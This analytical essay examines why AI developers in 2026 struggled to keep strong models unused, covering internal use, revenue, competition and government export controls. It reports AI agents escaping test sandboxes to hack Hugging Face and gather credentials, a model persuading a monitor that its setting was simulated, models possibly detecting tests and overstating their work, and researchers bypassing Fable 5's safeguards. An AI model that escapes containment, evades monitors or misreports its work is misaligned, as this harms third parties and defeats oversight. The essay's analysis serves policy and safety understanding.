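Eighteen months before the Hugging Face incident, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued that developers were checking their models too late. Testing just before sale makes sense for products like cars and toys, where the danger comes from customers or falls on them, but a powerful AI model can endanger the public before it has any customers. Thieves may steal the weights, employees may misuse the model in secret, or the model may pursue ends that its developer did not intend. METR warned that this last danger could arise even during training.

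METR added that training is harder to undo than deployment. A company can end the risks of using a model by withdrawing it from customers or no longer using it internally, but the weights still exist, and somebody may steal them. METR therefore wanted developers to test for dangerous capabilities earlier, secure the weights, monitor internal use and disclose more about unreleased models.

The 2026 incidents support the central claim, since models that no customer could use broke into real organisations. They provide little evidence about theft or misuse by staff. The models' behaviour also differed from METR's examples of misaligned AI, which included sabotaging research, copying its own weights out of the company and recruiting human supporters. Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond the exercises they were given. Some of OpenAI's agents went further and stopped working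 on their own tasks to collect access and credentials for the group, though this also began as an attempt to pass a test.

METR's advice to test earlier in development is sensible, but most of the break-ins occurred during this kind of test. A developer that tests earlier without improving its isolation will run dangerous agents sooner.

One reply is that these were ordinary security failures. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, an article for the security company Sophos, McKerchar sees the Hugging Face case as mainly a failure of containment, in which long-established security practices still decide the outcome. Much of the evidence supports this view. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. OpenAI had not run its usual monitoring of the models' written reasoning on the tests in question,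 and it estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

Both companies have since tightened their controls. OpenAI requires stronger sandboxes and monitors all RL and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as running the models it covers. Anthropic paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks and built software that detects escape attempts. During tests, the software blocks the attempt, ends the task and alerts a person. The version for training needed changes, because RL might otherwise have taught the model to evade it.

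Agents also have far fewer opportunities to reach outsiders in tests than in general use. An agent in a sandbox can reach them only if the isolation fails or the testers leave a connection open, whereas many customers deliberately connect agents to real systems. Anthropic eventually searched about 481 million transcripts, including some from RL environments, and found nothing else as serious as the four incidents. In an initial scan of its own tests, METR (2026) found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. Such searches can miss cases, as Anthropic's first one did, but their results make it unlikely that agents in training are constantly breaking into other people's computers.

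The reply works less well for OpenAI than for the others. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, and the agents escaped through flaws nobody had known about, so correct configuration would not have been enough. Monitoring can fail too. When Anthropic ran one of its new monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor missed the attack because the model's reasoning persuaded it that the setting was simulated.

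Newer models behave better, though not reliably. In Anthropic's simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the reason. Better training may have changed the models, or they may have detected the test.

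A developer therefore can't train long-horizon skill without running agents, but it may be able to keep them from affecting anyone else. The incidents show only that isolation sometimes fails. Most of the damage came from tests of hacking ability with the safeguards off, which a developer can run rarely and under stricter isolation than its other work. The unauthorised internet access in OpenAI's training runs is harder to dismiss, because a developer can't produce the skill without training. Once training and testing are over, the developer can stop the agents altogether by putting the weights in storage, as OpenAI did with its prototype. The weights could still be stolen, and any further testing or training means running the agents again.

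## The pull to use a withheld model inside the company

The engineers and researchers who would have to leave a finished model unused are the people with the most to gain from using it. In 2026 Anthropic withheld two strong models from the public and used both on its own projects.

### Two withheld models at work

Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. By April, according to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), they were using it heavily for coding, generating data and other agentic work. This included work on research, model training, security and safeguards, sometimes without frequent human involvement. Anthropic let the model use computing resources but gave it no power over access controls, the settings that determine who can enter which systems. The company considered it highly capable, though not fully reliable, at many tasks that would take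 a human specialist hours or days.

Anthropic wrote in the model's system card that it withheld the model because of the large increase in the model's capabilities. The same increase made the model more useful to Anthropic's staff.

The second model was Model 2, which Anthropic described in its August 2026 risk report and had no plans to release. According to Axios, the company called it a "noticeable improvement" for many internal tasks, though a smaller jump than the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz recounts that Anthropic held a short review, mostly discussions among the main people concerned, before deploying the model, at first only in parts of the company with better controls.

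The closest thing to a measurement of Model 2's advantage comes from CoBench, an internal Anthropic test. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the tested model receives a snapshot of the company's code, logs, documents and internal messages from a time when engineers faced a problem they later solved. It has to find the root cause, and another model grades its answer against the cause the engineers found. Mowshowitz cites scores from the August report of 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for Model 2. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff completely would score at least 85%.

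Mowshowitz treats these scores as a measure of how well a model could substitute for researchers. But CoBench covers only part of a researcher's job. It tests whether a model can find the cause of a known fault, not whether it can choose what to study or judge whether a result matters. The comparison with Mythos Preview is also somewhat unfair, because Anthropic left out the problems that Mythos Preview solved reliably, which probably lowered its score more than Model 2's. The 12.5-point lead over Mythos 5 is less open to this objection.

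Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's general capability index, which combines many tests. Mowshowitz equates this to about a month of progress. He guesses that Anthropic didn't give Model 2 the full range of general skills because it intended the model for internal work. If he is right, Model 2 is more a tool Anthropic made for its own staff than a product it held back.

Neither model was close to replacing the staff. Anthropic wrote that even the later Mythos 5.1 often stated guesses as facts, exaggerated how complete its work was and ignored important instructions. But a model can be well worth using long before it can replace anyone. METR (2026) made a similar point in its May review of Anthropic's previous risk report, on Opus 4.6, writing that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI would substantially speed up AI research before fully automating it. METR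 also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in its staff survey as a negative one, and recommended a larger sample.

### Why an idle model is expensive

By the time a developer decides whether to use a model, it has already paid for the training. Running the model takes computing power but provides research labour, which is otherwise scarce and very expensive. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) quotes a researcher who used round numbers to suggest that $100,000 of computing power might do work that would cost $1,000,000 in researchers' salaries.

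The developer could also sell that computing power by running models for customers. If customers pay twice what the computing costs, the developer chooses between $200,000 in revenue and research worth $1,000,000. On these numbers, it should prefer research unless customers will pay more than ten times what the computing costs.

But the ten-to-one ratio can't hold for unlimited amounts of research. The first agents can do the most valuable work, while later ones may have to wait for someone to check their results or for experiments, which also need computing power. A developer that wants the most from its hardware would add agents until the next $100,000 of computing produced research worth only $200,000, and sell the rest of its computing. The leading developers do have such a mixture of internal use and sales.

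A developer that withholds a model has ruled out selling access to it, but can still use the same hardware to run a weaker model for customers and its own researchers. If $100,000 of computing produced $800,000 worth of research with the weaker model and $1,000,000 worth with the withheld one, not using the withheld model would cost the developer $200,000. The pull to use a withheld model therefore depends on how much better it is than the next-best model the staff may use. The pull must have been strong for Mythos Preview, which was far ahead of Opus 4.6.

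A withheld model can also earn money indirectly. One of the researchers in the study by Field and colleagues expected developers to keep their largest models to themselves and sell cheaper models trained on the large models' outputs, a technique called distillation. The developer would profit from the large model's skill without giving rivals the chance to distil it themselves.

The salary comparison leaves out the effect on later models, which may be the strongest reason to use a withheld model internally. Suppose a new model takes six months to develop, and help from its predecessor cuts this by a fifth, to 4.8 months. Five generations would then take 24 months for a developer that used its models internally and 30 months for one that didn't. The six-month gap assumes a constant saving, but the saving would probably grow, since each model should be a better assistant than the one before.

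Nobody outside the companies knows how much using their own models speeds up their research. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had not seen AI produce a sustained doubling in its pace of research, but warned that its indicators lag and might miss a very recent acceleration. It also believed that internal use of recent models had been key to maintaining its current rate of progress. If so, a developer that stopped using its models internally would fall below its current pace.

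### What researchers expected in 2025

Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, before Mythos Preview existed. They found seven through a search for papers on self-improving AI and related subjects, eight through conference workshops, and ten through personal contacts and earlier participants' recommendations. Of the 25, seven worked at leading AI companies and four had worked at one. The others included nine academics.

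Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve AI systems with advanced coding or research skills for internal use. They were more divided on whether companies would release models that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Of the 20 who took a clear position, ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected a public release, and six gave mixed answers, for example that it would depend on the company.

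| Reason to keep such models internal | Interviews in which it came up | The argument |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Competitive advantage | 12 | A released model would speed up rivals' work |
| Limited computing power | 10 | Research is a better use of it than serving customers |
| Security | 6 | Others could copy, distil or misuse the model |

On the other side, interviewees in ten interviews mentioned the need for revenue and investment as a reason to release a model, and those in seven mentioned the possibility that governments would intervene.

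These reasons don't all imply that the developer will use the model. It could keep a model from rivals, or protect it from copying, just as well by leaving it in storage. Only the argument about computing power depends on the company using the model internally. Field and colleagues sorted the answers into internal, public and mixed, with no category for an unused model, so the study can't show how many participants thought a developer might store a model without using it. Many of them did see faster research as the main attraction of keeping models internal. One academic expected that, once AI could run the whole research cycle, people would become the bottleneck and companies would try to remove them "by all means".

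The sample is small and in large part self-selected. Field and colleagues invited people partly for their interest in self-improving AI, and only about one in seven took part, so people who take the idea seriously are probably over-represented. Claude, an AI model, sorted the participants' positions on release into categories. The interviews are useful mainly as a record of how informed people reasoned before the events of 2026, and the counts are weak evidence of what researchers in general believed.

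### How much research the agents do

By 2026 the companies were publishing their own figures. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that its median researcher used coding agents modestly in January but used more than $600 worth a day by mid-August, at customer prices. Researchers at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 worth. Agents ran for the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days for each one a person worked. Before June, agents had run for fewer total hours than people worked.

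The three-quarters figure counts the hours that agents ran, including hours they wasted, so it does not mean that agents did three quarters of the research. People still set the priorities and judged the results, and high-level planning made up a tiny fraction of what the agents produced. On tasks whose outcome OpenAI could establish, the agents' success rates generally rose between January and July. But on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, over half of the successes needed at least one human intervention. The agents were most obviously useful for troubleshooting. Several teams that held office hours to help researchers with failed experiments saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them.

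Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, noticed that the chart of spending per researcher levelled off at around $150 a day in early summer, then climbed steeply from late July to about $600. His best guess is that employees had just gained access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, the pull to use a stronger model quadrupled spending in weeks. His explanation is plausible, but the chart alone can't confirm it. A more expensive model could raise spending without doing more work, and on 7 August OpenAI placed new security restrictions on Astra, which should have made it harder to use.

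Anthropic also measures how much of its AI research and development Claude leads under human supervision. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated this share at 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February. Staff first got access to Mythos Preview in late February, so the rise coincides with their use of much stronger models, some of them withheld from the public. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and it is hard to distinguish leading a piece of work from doing most of it under direction.

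Anthropic's figure can't be compared with OpenAI's, and each company measured itself. OpenAI also had a target to meet, since it had promised an "automated research intern" by September 2026 and announced in its post that month that it had one. Even if the true figures were half as large, agents would have become a substantial part of both companies' research within a year. Leaving the best model unused in August 2026 would have disrupted many people's daily work, whereas in January the median OpenAI researcher would hardly have noticed.

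### The debate over keeping models internal

On 24 November 2026, during the debate over internal-only models, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. According to the report, both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and internal tests had shown that these models were hard to control. Some employees thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted training to stop.

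OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

Anthropic's own documents support its reply. Because so few outsiders had Mythos Preview, Anthropic's April risk assessment considered only what the model might do inside the company. Even without customers, the model might deliberately do poor safety research, plant weaknesses in code, corrupt the training data of later models, or copy itself to outside computers. Anthropic had given it enough access to attempt most of these, so the company couldn't rely on limited permissions to rule any of them out.

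Anthropic judged the overall risk to be very low in April, mainly because it had found no sign that the model had dangerous goals and because it monitored internal use. The monitoring has gaps. According to Mowshowitz, automated monitors check much of what the company's internal agents do, but people read only about 50 of the flagged transcripts a week. In August, Anthropic raised its risk assessment to "low" after the incidents in its hacking tests.

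Keeping a model internal prevents customers from misusing it, which is a serious reason to withhold a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview. The danger from the model's own actions, however, may be greater inside the company, where it can reach the code and data used to build the next model. Anthropic's reply is convenient for a company that sells models, because it weakens the case against releasing them. But it is an equally good argument for leaving a model in storage, where criminals can't use it and it can't damage the company's research.

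Anthropic had not drawn that conclusion in August. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of Astra and tightening its internal practices, while Anthropic held that its most capable models needed no pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its risk report. Axios saw this as a reversal of roles, since Anthropic had usually been the more cautious of the two in public.

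### Models that developers restricted or left unused

If possession always led to use, no developer would leave a capable model alone. A few have, at least partly.

The clearest case is the OpenAI prototype that attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI encrypted the model and barred its researchers from using it. The company had just seen the model do serious harm, and its researchers had other strong models to work with, including GPT-5.6 Sol.

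Anthropic didn't expect to use its Model 1 widely, even internally. According to Mowshowitz, it was broadly similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, which the staff already had, so Anthropic lost very little by leaving it mostly unused. The same is probably true of many of the exploratory versions that Anthropic trains without meaning to release. Model 2 also began as an exploratory version, but it was better for internal work than the models the staff already had, and they used it heavily.

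Astra shows what happens when a developer restricts a model without banning it. On 7 August, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that Astra might have critical hacking skills, and it began requiring researchers to run the model in more secure environments. Over the next week, the computing power that researchers gave to RL on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The amount they gave to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had used roughly a quarter of that computing power, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

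OpenAI concluded that computing power displaced by a restriction naturally moves to other work. This is encouraging for a developer considering a reserve, because storing one model need not leave expensive hardware idle. It also suggests that a developer can enforce its own restrictions at short notice. But the figures come from a single week and describe computing used to train and study models, not to run them as assistants. They show that researchers found other uses for the hardware, but not how much research OpenAI lost because of the change.

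A company can also set narrower limits on a model it keeps using. Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview for almost anything except managing access controls, and they received Model 2 in stages. Such limits reduce the danger of internal use, but a company that sets them still expects to use the model.

When developers have left a model unused even internally, they had either seen a specific danger or had another model that was about as good. No leading developer is known to have shelved a model that it considered safe enough to run and that was clearly better than anything else its staff could use.

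That absence is weaker evidence than it seems, because a company has little to report about a model it isn't using. In its policy on risk reports, for instance, Anthropic singles out internal models that do large-scale autonomous research. The public is therefore much more likely to hear about a withheld model that is heavily used than about an unused one. The known cases also come from companies that train such models to use them. OpenAI says it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and a company with that aim has no reason to leave a good research agent unused unless it seems dangerous.

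A developer that trained a model to hold in reserve would start with a different aim, but it would face the same disadvantages. These might be small at first, because its researchers could keep using a released model that was nearly as good. The disadvantages would grow if the developer kept training stronger models and storing them, since each one would widen the gap between the best model the company owned and the best its staff could use.

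## The pressures from outside to release, and to hold back

A developer that persuades its own staff not to use a strong model still faces pressure from customers, investors, competitors and governments. The pseudonymous independent researcher Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competition will always favour deploying agents. The essay predates today's coding agents but remains the usual starting point for this debate.

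### Why agents might outcompete tools

Gwern was answering a proposal to build only "tool AI", which would work out the best course of action and leave people to approve and carry it out. Holden Karnofsky, who introduced the term in 2011, gave the example of Google Maps, which scores the possible routes and displays the best one but leaves the driving to the user. An agent would make the same calculation and then act on it. Gwern expects tools to lose out to agents for two reasons, one economic and one related to learning.

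The economic reason is that people are slow. Suppose an AI system needs nine hours for a job and a person needs one more hour to check it. If the system becomes ten times faster, the whole job takes 1.9 hours instead of ten, which is only about five times faster. The job can never take less than an hour, however fast the system gets. As the AI improves, the person's check takes up a larger share of the total time, so there is more to gain from removing the person.

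People may also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where human players use chess programs, the humans at first chose most of the moves. Later they mostly picked among the programs' suggestions, and from around 2007 their mistakes, including slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games. Gwern adds that customers want the result rather than advice, just as a driver would rather be at the destination than know the best way to get there.

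The best objection is that companies have many options between approving every step and approving none. A company can let an agent work for hours inside tight limits, check the finished product, and require permission only for actions that are hard to undo. This keeps most of the speed and much of the control. Trading firms similarly use automated systems that act faster than any person could, but only in ways the firm has allowed. Gwern accepts that laws, fear of rare disasters and the risk of many copies failing at once may slow or even stop the adoption of agents. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which Gwern lists as a contrary work, argues that narrow tools will win economically.

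This objection shows that competition need not remove all human control, but it doesn't much help a developer that wants to deploy no agents, because an agent working within limits is still an agent. Early experience with Claude Mythos Preview also supports Gwern's argument. Developers who used it interactively found it too slow and its benefits unclear, according to Understanding AI, while many testers said that for the first time they could leave a model to work alone on tasks lasting many hours. If Anthropic had sold the model only as an adviser, it would have been selling it for the use that users valued least.

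Gwern's second reason is that acting makes a system more intelligent. A learner that chooses its own examples can learn from far fewer. Suppose it has to find the point on a line where the correct answer changes from "no" to "yes". With random examples, the number it needs to bring its error down to ε is roughly proportional to 1/ε. If it can choose each example, it can halve the remaining interval every time, so the number grows only with log(1/ε). An error of one in a thousand takes on the order of 1,000 random examples, compared with about ten chosen ones.

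Another of Gwern's examples is AlphaGo, which reached professional level at Go by imitating human games and became superhuman by playing against itself. Gwern also offers a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can choose only to give advice, so it can do whatever a tool can, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

Much of what Gwern calls action, however, is harmless. A system that picks its next training example or adjusts its own learning rate has no power over anything outside the computer. Language models also still get most of their knowledge from predicting a fixed body of text. But Gwern was right that models learn long tasks by attempting them. This supports training agents, not deploying them. A developer that trains a model and keeps it in reserve already has the learning benefit, and gives up only the economic benefit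 of deployment.

### What a society would give up

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, tries to estimate the economic benefit by comparing two hypothetical economies from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI only makes people more productive, while in Agent World it can replace them completely, in both ordinary work and research.

If Y is output, K is capital, A is the level of technology and L is the number of human workers, the two economies produce:

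Tool World: Y = Kᵅ × (A × L)¹⁻ᵅ

Agent World: Y = Kᵅ × (A × (L + ωN))¹⁻ᵅ

N is the number of AI agents, and ω is how much work one agent does compared with one person, which Sytsma set between 1 and 10. Capital's share, α, is 0.35. If the agents did as much work as all the human workers together, output would immediately grow by a factor of 2⁰·⁶⁵, or about 1.57. The number of agents depends on the stock of computing hardware, whose price falls by 15% a year until it reaches 1% of its 2025 level. Agents also do research, which raises A.

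Nobody knows most of the values that matter, such as how many agents a given amount of hardware can run. Sytsma therefore ran 1,000 simulations, each with a different combination of values drawn from wide ranges. Tool World grew by an average of 2.0% a year and Agent World by 5.8%. The mean gap was 3.8 percentage points and the median was 2.6. By 2045, Agent World's economy was on average about 3.6 times the size of Tool World's.

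A few simulations with explosive growth raise that last average, including some in which Agent World ended up several orders of magnitude larger. With the median gap, Agent World would be about 1.7 times the size of Tool World after 20 years, which is still a very large difference. Tool World grew faster in about 2% of the simulations, but only by about 0.1 points a year. In those cases the agents were inefficient and computing power was scarce.

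The direction of the result is built into the model. Sytsma calls it unsurprising, because the size of the human population limits growth in Tool World but not in Agent World. He also assumes that agents are safe, that they can do any human job and that society adapts without disruption. The safety assumption matters most here, because developers withheld several 2026 models over doubts that release would be safe. Sytsma calculates that giving up agents until 2045 would be worthwhile if it brought benefits outside the model, such as greater safety, worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times a year's GDP. He doesn't claim that the benefits of agents outweigh the dangers.

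These are incentives for a whole society, and no single company can choose Tool World. If one developer shelves its agent while others sell theirs, the world still gets nearly all of the growth, but the cautious developer gets less of the revenue. Even a developer that sells agents receives only part of what its customers gain. The model is therefore more useful for understanding why a government might want agents in use than why a company would sell them. Sytsma estimates, with a great deal of uncertainty, that bringing Agent World's takeoff forward by one year is worth around 60% of GDP.

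### The record of withheld models

Developers have sometimes temporarily resisted these incentives. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but withheld the full model because it could write convincing fake news. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* recounts that the company released successively larger versions from May and the full model in November. The feared harms had not appeared, probably in part because similar models were already available. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release had achieved little because others could easily replicate the work, but that it might set a useful precedent.

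With Mythos Preview, Anthropic had much stronger evidence of danger. The model had found flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and it could write programs to exploit them. Logan Graham, who led the team that tested it for such dangers, said in Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* that the company had never formally planned to make this version generally available. In late May, Anthropic reported "swift progress" on safeguards. On 9 June it released Fable 5, which *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) describes as the company's first Mythos-class model for general use.

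The main example from OpenAI is GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI disclosed the model's possible hacking skill on 7 August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). By 1 September, it had concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model reached "Critical", the highest level in its safety policy. A suitably equipped Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, as Axios reported in *AI models are becoming unknowable*.

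| Model | Who had access in the meantime | Stated reason | How long | What ended it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 (2019) | OpenAI, with smaller versions for the public | Convincing fake text | About nine months | The feared harms did not appear |
| GPT-4 (2022–23) | OpenAI staff and invited testers | Safety testing and improvement | About six months | Release in March 2023 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | Anthropic staff, then 40 to 50 outside organisations | Hacking skill | About two months from the announcement | Release of Fable 5, a similar model with stronger safeguards |
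| Claude Fable 5 (2026) | No customers during the suspension | US export controls | 12 June to 1 July | The US government lifted the controls |
| Claude Mythos 5 (2026) | Selected partners, except from 12 to 26 June | Hacking skill, then export controls | No general release | Limited access resumed from 26 June |
| GPT-5.6 (2026) | A small group of government-approved partners | US government request over security | OpenAI's chief executive hoped for a couple of weeks | Release in stages |
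| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | OpenAI staff, under stricter controls | Possible critical hacking skill | 7 August to 3 September | New safeguards, with the strongest hacking functions still restricted |
| Model 2 (2026) | Anthropic staff | An exploratory version, never meant for release | No release planned as of August | Still withheld in August |

These cases differ too much to form a single trend. GPT-4's delay, which Stix and colleagues reported, was mostly preparation for a product launch. The US government stopped the sale of Fable 5, and Anthropic gave no safety reason for keeping Model 2 internal. GPT-2, Mythos Preview and Astra are the only cases in which a developer chose to postpone general release because it feared what outsiders, or the model itself, might do. Those delays lasted about nine months, two months and four weeks, respectively.

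The developer did not plan to keep the capability from the public permanently in any of the three cases. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, it said it aimed to let customers use models of that class safely and on a large scale. The 2026 delays ended because the developers had better safeguards, not because the capability had proved harmless. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests that used tricks to get past its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of tests and Astra never did. These are large improvements, but OpenAI itself decided how much improvement was enough, and it stood to profit from the release.

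Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence with two colleagues in June 2024 to avoid this cycle by selling nothing before superintelligence. Investors gave the company $1 billion within three months. Sutskever was less firm in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, saying that going straight to superintelligence was still the plan but might change if progress took a long time, or because there was value in letting the world see powerful AI at work. The company's funding shows that investors will pay for research without sales. At the time of the interview, the company had not yet publicly shown a leading model, so it had given up little by holding back.

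### Revenue and the share offerings

Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $14 billion in mid-February 2026 to $30 billion in early April, according to Understanding AI. For most of that time, Mythos Preview was in use by the company's staff but not by its customers. A developer can evidently grow very fast without selling its best model, at least if its second-best model sells well.

Commercial motives can also favour keeping a model from customers. Withholding Mythos Preview may have cost Anthropic little, because the company was short of computing power and had already reduced customers' usage limits at busy times. The model was expensive to run, and its price for partners was five times that of Claude Opus 4.6. A company whose chips are all in use earns more from a new model only if customers will pay more for each hour of computing. Understanding AI suggests that the shortage was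 one reason for the delay, and that Anthropic may also have wanted to keep competitors from learning from the model, as they had learned from OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1.

The two companies also needed investors. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026) reported in late May that Anthropic was close to completing a funding round that valued it at more than $900 billion, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI were discussing public share offerings. Anthropic announced its plan for a wider release of Mythos-level models at the same time. The timing is equally consistent with investors wanting a product and with Anthropic's explanation, which was better safeguards.

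By early September, OpenAI and Anthropic had to persuade investors that they would grow quickly and governments that they were being careful, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*. Anthropic went public on 19 November and raised about $81 billion, according to the Associated Press. OpenAI had been at an earlier stage of the process in September.

Mills's Axios report, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026), appeared five days after the offering. Some employees also feared that executives would put profits before safety, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quotes the words "even when it costs us" from Anthropic's reply that it might hold back.

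IBTimes UK also notes that Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price before the market opened that day. The drop is poor evidence that investors punish caution, because share prices move for many reasons and the news was about danger as much as delay. Fortune reported that by 4 December the shares stood about 45% above the offer price. A better test will come when Anthropic has to tell its new shareholders that it is postponing a product they expected.

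### Customers and competitors

Customers' complaints have so far affected safeguards more visibly than release dates. Fable 5 blocked many harmless requests because Anthropic had set its filters to stop anything that looked even slightly dangerous. On 1 September the company introduced updated models that intervened 85% less often on medical and biological questions. For some users, cybersecurity interventions per session fell by about 60%. Axios links the change to customers' complaints about refusals.

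Fewer interventions don't necessarily mean weaker protection, since a more accurate filter also intervenes by mistake less often. But the safeguards had allowed Anthropic to end the delay, and paying customers had good reason to want them relaxed. OpenAI may face the same complaints about Astra. The company warned that its monitoring would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, especially when an agent had been running for a long time.

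Competitors affect the release date more directly. In 2024, Anthropic reportedly kept its larger Opus models for internal use while selling the smaller Sonnet models. Understanding AI suggests that it resumed selling Opus to compete with OpenAI's o3. That motive is a guess, but it fits a wider pattern that Aaron Levie, the head of the software company Box, described to Axios as a treadmill on which developers constantly overtake one another.

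In April, Graham expected other companies to release models comparable to Mythos Preview within six to 18 months. OpenAI was already finishing a similar model for a small group of companies. By late June, it had GPT-5.6 ready, and a source described the model's capability to Axios as "Mythos-like" (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*). Anthropic had released Fable 5 about two weeks earlier. It said its safeguards had made the release possible, and it had doubled the number of people working on them in the month before launch. The prospect of a competing model would explain the hurry, but it wouldn't mean the safeguards were any less real.

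OpenAI's delay of Astra is the best evidence that a developer can resist this pressure for a time. Anthropic was not slowing down, and OpenAI acknowledged that its new security measures had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It still held back Astra for four weeks and its largest RL run until 28 August. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety organisation Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the pause. If he is right, caution can help a developer compete for staff even while making it harder to compete for customers. Freedman also expected market pressure to help determine how long such efforts last.

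When Anthropic weakened its commitment to pause in February, it argued that the world could become less safe if one developer stopped while less careful ones continued (quoted in Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). In June it called for a global pause and also released Fable 5. The two are compatible, because a company that fears losing ground to competitors may want everyone to stop and still refuse to stop alone. The February argument is also convenient for Anthropic, since it justifies continuing whenever a competitor might.

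### Governments on both sides

In June 2026, the US government showed that it could stop the sale of a finished model within hours. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. On 12 June, three days after release, the government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order required the company to keep foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality right away, so it cut off access for all users.

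Anthropic argued that the danger was small. In its tests, several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new filter, which blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models.

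The government got commitments in return. According to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on releasing future models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic also promised designated agencies earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security.

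Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6, two White House offices asked the company to limit the model at first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complied but told staff that this was not the company's preferred long-term arrangement. He later wrote that he had no objection to extensive safety testing but didn't like "the government picking the customers".

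Others in the president's circle wanted the opposite. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, warned that it would be dangerous for the United States to abandon its strategy for winning the AI race. In Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, the investor Paul Kedrosky called the restrictions "hugely bearish", because investors may value AI companies less if the government can delay their best products. Restrictions on releasing a model thus created new pressure to release it, from people worried about China or share prices. But some investors objected mainly to the uncertainty. Mark Pincus, who had invested in OpenAI and Anthropic, supported clear regulation and complained of a "moving target".

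The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic adds a different kind of pressure, because a government may want for itself a model that a developer is holding back. Axios reported in April that the two had been feuding for months, and Insurance Journal described a standoff over AI safeguards. The dispute concerns what a powerful customer may do with a model, not when the public gets it. An official who wants to keep a strong hacking model from the public might be much less willing to see it go unused.

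In August, OpenAI voluntarily told the White House that it was delaying Astra. Political pressure to hold back grew after the November reports of employees' fears, as several Democratic politicians demanded tighter oversight. Senator Brian Schatz said that waiting until the following year was indefensible, and Neera Tanden, a former White House adviser, argued that companies should not release technology that nobody can control.

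Yet the US government's actions in June only concerned who could use a model. In both cases, approved organisations could use the strongest models before the general public could. Officials wanted to test models early and wanted defenders to have them before attackers did. A developer that postponed public release for safety reasons could expect some official support, but nothing in these events suggests that the government would have supported leaving the model unused.

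### What a capability lead would change

A developer far enough ahead of its competitors could wait without losing customers to them. How much this would save depends on how much of the cost of waiting comes from competition. Anthropic's annualized revenue in April was $30 billion, or $2.5 billion a month. If a new model would raise this by a fifth, or $500 million a month, a two-month delay would cost $1 billion in sales. If a competitor also released a similar model first and took a tenth of Anthropic's existing business for a year, the delay would cost another $3 billion.

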